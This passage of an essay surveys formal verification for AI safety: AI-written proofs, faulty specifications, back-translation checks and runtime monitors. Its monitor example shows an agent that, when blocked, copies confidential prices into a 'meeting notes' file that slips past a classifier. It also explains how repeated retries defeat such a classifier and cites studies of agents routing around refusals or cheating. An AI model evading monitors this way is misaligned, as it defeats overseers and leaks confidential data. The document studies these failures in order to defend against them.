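Their proposal explains evaluators' judgments better than preferences do, but it doesn't make evaluators more reliable. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge correctness, which is a standard rather than a matter of taste, and the trained models still misled them.

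### An experiment to tell the views apart

Researchers could compare the approaches on tasks whose right answers they know but evaluators struggle to check. They would build three agents using the same evaluators and hours of feedback. One would maximize a reward model's score. Another would follow rules that a program had drawn from the feedback and people had then read, corrected and finalized. The third would track several possible goals and an estimate of how often evaluators err, and could ask questions. The researchers would then change the environment, as in the example of the forwarded price lists, count each agent's mistakes and questions, and record any harm it did while learning.

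If giving evaluators more time or better tools closed the gap between approval and correctness, approval would be a good enough target for such tasks. Formal methods researchers would have the better case if the fixed rules survived the change and readers had caught the bad rules beforehand. Assistance games would gain support if the agent asked questions only when its possible goals conflicted, but lose support if it was confidently wrong because it had overestimated its evaluators.

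To test the claim about roles, the researchers could ask each evaluator whether they would want an answer for themselves and whether a good assistant should have given it. If people agreed much more on the second question, developers would have a good reason to ask that one.

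## Does cheap proof leave the specification as the main difficulty?

Proving that the seL4 kernel matches its specification took about 20 person-years. AI systems now write much longer proofs in days, which weakens the oldest practical objection to formal methods, the labor they require. Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction* and pointed out that a language model's fabrications do little harm here, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, argues that security may come to depend on proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them.

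Kleppmann also expected specification to become the main difficulty, since someone still has to know that the proved properties are the ones people cared about. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is based on the same assumption and funds tools that help people inspect specifications. If they are right, easier proof makes formal methods practical for AI safety only where people can say what to prove.

### Turning a test into a theorem

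In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests. OSS-Fuzz uses *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. For each part of a library they want to fuzz, developers write a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

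These test programs already imply a requirement, that the library should survive whatever bytes it receives. A fuzzer checks this only for the inputs it happens to try. Anthropic and Theorem converted the tests automatically into theorems of the form

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(x) ends normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a program ends normally if it exits without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of a list) or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

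Claude proved the property for 239 test programs, writing the proofs for Rocq, a widely used proof checker. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

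The theorems are about compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. But they depend on mathematical models of the chip and of how Linux runs a program, and they cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a chip design that is easier to model than the far more common x86. On October 30, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers an x86 Linux program from start to finish. The companies involved believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

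### When the statement already exists

The no-crash requirement takes almost no effort to write because the same sentence fits every library, but that generality also makes it weak. A mail gate that released every file would never crash, so the theorem would be true of it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, called logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules for how a program should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tests four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Even when such a search finds logic bugs, it can't show that none are left.

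Proving that a program's output is right requires a statement of what the right output is. Mathematicians often have one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2, and anyone who knows some algebra can check that a formal version matches it. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and people could know what it had proved without reading those lines.

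Some software also comes with a statement to prove. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. Cryptographers have spent decades defining what secrecy means for encrypted messaging. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, in more than three million lines of proof. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messages but not the rest of Signal's library.

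An existing program can also serve as the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, the task is to translate code from one proof language to another, and a tool uses the original code to generate the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. This works for any number of programs, though a faithful translation also preserves the original's mistakes.

Python has a manual but no precise specification, so in practice its correct behavior is whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy CPython's functions into the proof language Lean and compare each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviewed the work. The agents have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems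 are about the copies, and the evidence that the copies match CPython comes from testing.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a proof checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the program or whether the theorem matches what people want.

Researchers asked Claude to formally describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. On a benchmark of such tasks, descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

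One example starts from a deliberately false claim, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51." The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean translated the claim but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would correctly accept the proof.

Bugs can also lie outside the theorem. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how ten agents built a zlib program called lean-zip and proved it correct without human help. Fuzzing then ran it 105 million times. The results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) include no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Both bugs that turned up were in parts that the proofs did not cover.

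In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program were verified. When a proof took years, readers could assume that the researchers had chosen a property worth proving, because their reputations depended on the choice. Other researchers then reviewed the work and built on it. AI removes this filter, because proving a trivial theorem about a program now takes an afternoon, and the program can then be called "formally verified" just as seL4 is. Keles adds that some software has no general notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, since seat design has guidelines and tastes but no formula.

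### How often formal statements match the intent

Several groups have measured how well language models write specifications. A verifier's approval is a poor measure, because every program satisfies a contract that requires nothing. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 contracts for Java programs that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% set no requirement for the result, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. One contract, for a program that swaps capital and small letters, required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a program that always returned Q would have passed.

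Misu and colleagues then checked the contracts against correct outputs and altered, incorrect ones. Only 35.6% of the contracts accepted most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the incorrect ones. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken. Coding agents wrote good contracts for more of the tasks when they received the results of these checks as they worked.

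Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to specify 164 short programs. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46, or 28%. But a specification passed only if a language model could prove that it accepted every correct example, and each program had about 756 examples. When human experts had written and reviewed the specifications, the best model still completed these proofs for only 50 of the 164. The 28% therefore probably reflects weak proving at least as much as weak specifications, and models have become much better at proofs since then.

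*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a still lower figure. Models had to turn English comments into TLA+, a language based on temporal logic that Amazon uses to check the design of its storage systems. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed a model checker. This figure pools 25 open-weight models, some of them tiny, and the best one passed 14 of 26 tasks. No attempt passed with the other three methods, where the checker reported missing modules and conflicting folders. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and three other proprietary models with only one of those three methods, so the study is poor evidence about leading models. Even a specification that passes the checker can describe the wrong system.

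### Translating the formula back into English

If models write specifications, other models can help check them. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) collected 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement in English and a formal statement that may or may not match it. In their opening example, the requirement is to sort a list, but the formal version requires only that the output be in increasing order, not that it contain the same items. A program that always returns an empty list therefore satisfies it. In their set for Dafny, a language for verified programs, all 182 faulty pairs came with code that passed verification.

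A model that has read the requirement "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the formal statement, so asking it whether the two agree is an unreliable check. Claimcheck therefore uses two models. The first translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares that translation with the requirement. In one case the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation was "all elements except the last one", and the second model flagged the difference.

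The table gives the average of two rates: the share of matching pairs a method accepts and the share of faulty pairs it catches.

| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with a list of errors to look for | Claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |

For Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of faulty contracts and accepted 91.7% of good ones. At those rates, if an AI system wrote 1,000 contracts and 100 were faulty, claimcheck would pass about 831, including five or six faulty ones, and a person would have to look at the other 169. This would greatly reduce the work of human review, but claimcheck makes errors at a measured rate and lacks the certainty of the proofs that follow. To know which pairs were faulty, Amster and colleagues used pairs in which someone had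 deliberately altered a correct text, for example by negating it. Mistakes that models make on their own may be harder to spot.

The method would probably have caught the flaw in the first email formula. A blind translation might read, "Whenever the agent sends a confidential file outside, there has been an approval at some earlier time." The company's rule says that a manager must have approved that particular file, and the difference is easy to see once both versions are in English. The method would not have caught the problem with linked spreadsheets, because the English rule doesn't mention them either. Claimcheck compares a formula with what people wrote, which may differ from what they want.

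### Proofs about code and proofs about its author

The Anthropic and DeepMind theorems are about programs that an AI system studied or wrote, and they would be just as true if a person had written the proofs. This is a great advantage for AI safety, because if Claude wrote the office's mail gate together with a proof, the company could rely on the theorem even if Claude were careless or hostile. But someone would have to read the theorem closely, because a hostile author could add behavior that the theorem doesn't cover, such as keeping a copy of every message.

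Easier proof writing removes neither of the main obstacles to proofs about the office agent itself, which are the exponential number of cases in a large network and the lack of a formula for a good email. A better prover can find shortcuts through the cases where they exist, but some true properties may have no short proof. Easier proof writing therefore leaves the specification and the model of the machine as the main difficulties for ordinary software, but proofs about large neural networks are still hard to produce.

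Developers can partly get around this by having an agent write a program for a task instead of doing the task itself. An agent that emails price lists every Monday could write a short mailing program, and a verifier could check that program once. This suits routine work better than replies to clients, which need judgment each time.

### The email rule as a runtime monitor

When nobody can prove how an agent will behave, a *runtime monitor* can check each action against a rule as the agent works, and block it if necessary. The mail gate is a runtime monitor for the repaired email rule. It doesn't have to store the whole history of approvals and edits, because at every step t it can update the one bit, s, that it keeps for each file:

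s(t) = approved(t) ∨ (s(t − 1) ∧ ¬edited(t)).

The symbol ∨ means "or". The monitor also needs each file to be labeled as confidential or not. Suppose nobody in the office labels files reliably, so the company uses a classifier, a network that takes each outgoing file as input and labels it.

| Step | Event | Bit for the file | Classifier's label | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tries to send a new price list to a client | 0 | Confidential | Blocks it |
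| 2 | The manager approves the list | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | The agent sends the list | 1 | Confidential | Lets it through |
| 4 | A colleague changes two prices | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | The agent tries to send the new version | 0 | Confidential | Blocks it |
| 6 | The agent copies the new prices into a file called "meeting notes" and sends that | 0 | Not confidential | Lets it through |

The monitor worked correctly at every step. At step 6 the classifier made a mistake, and the monitor enforced the rule for the label it received. A verification researcher can prove only that this monitor lets out no unapproved file *that the classifier labels confidential*.

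Suppose the classifier misses 2% of confidential files, so that a single attempt to send an unapproved one succeeds one time in 50. An agent that rewrites the file after each refusal gets another chance each time. If the chances are independent, it is more likely than not to succeed within 35 attempts. The company can stop the agent after the first refusal, or have the software mark every file that draws on a confidential one. Marking would have caught step 6 without a classifier, but it would also hold up many harmless messages, because most of what the agent writes draws on something confidential.

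### What monitors have achieved so far

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce a rule, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, a monitor reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

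In a study based on τ-bench, the benchmark of agents that carry out tasks with software tools, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often found another unsafe route, as the office agent did at step 6. Dantas and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks the verifier tax. A company that counted only blocked emails would consider such a monitor a success, so it should also count the tasks the agent finishes without breaking a rule.

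Specification was again the main difficulty. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from English into a standard language for planning problems had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade for certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in a narrow area. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study, and the tax might be much smaller for an agent that asked the manager after a refusal.

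Monitors are still worth having because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Most of the agents that cheated in Vaid's team experiments had a plain English rule against cheating in their instructions.

### How far the two methods now meet

The email monitor uses each community's method for a task the other handles badly. The classifier learns from examples what "confidential" means, which nobody could write as a formula. The formula tracks approvals and edits exactly, while a trained model may get them wrong after a long conversation. The company can report a proof about the gate and an error rate for the classifier, and improve either one separately.

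Language models now do much of the work in formal methods, including writing proofs, drafting specifications and helping to check those drafts against the English. The proof checker works independently of the models, and a person who reads the final theorem should too. If the same model writes the program, the specification and the review, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

The combination works best for rules whose structure matters, such as "only after approval" or "never twice". It helps much less with a rule like "always give honest advice". A verification researcher could write this as G(honest) and build a monitor for it, but a network would have to classify each answer as honest or not. The formula would add almost nothing to that classification, and the company would have to test the network like any other trained model.
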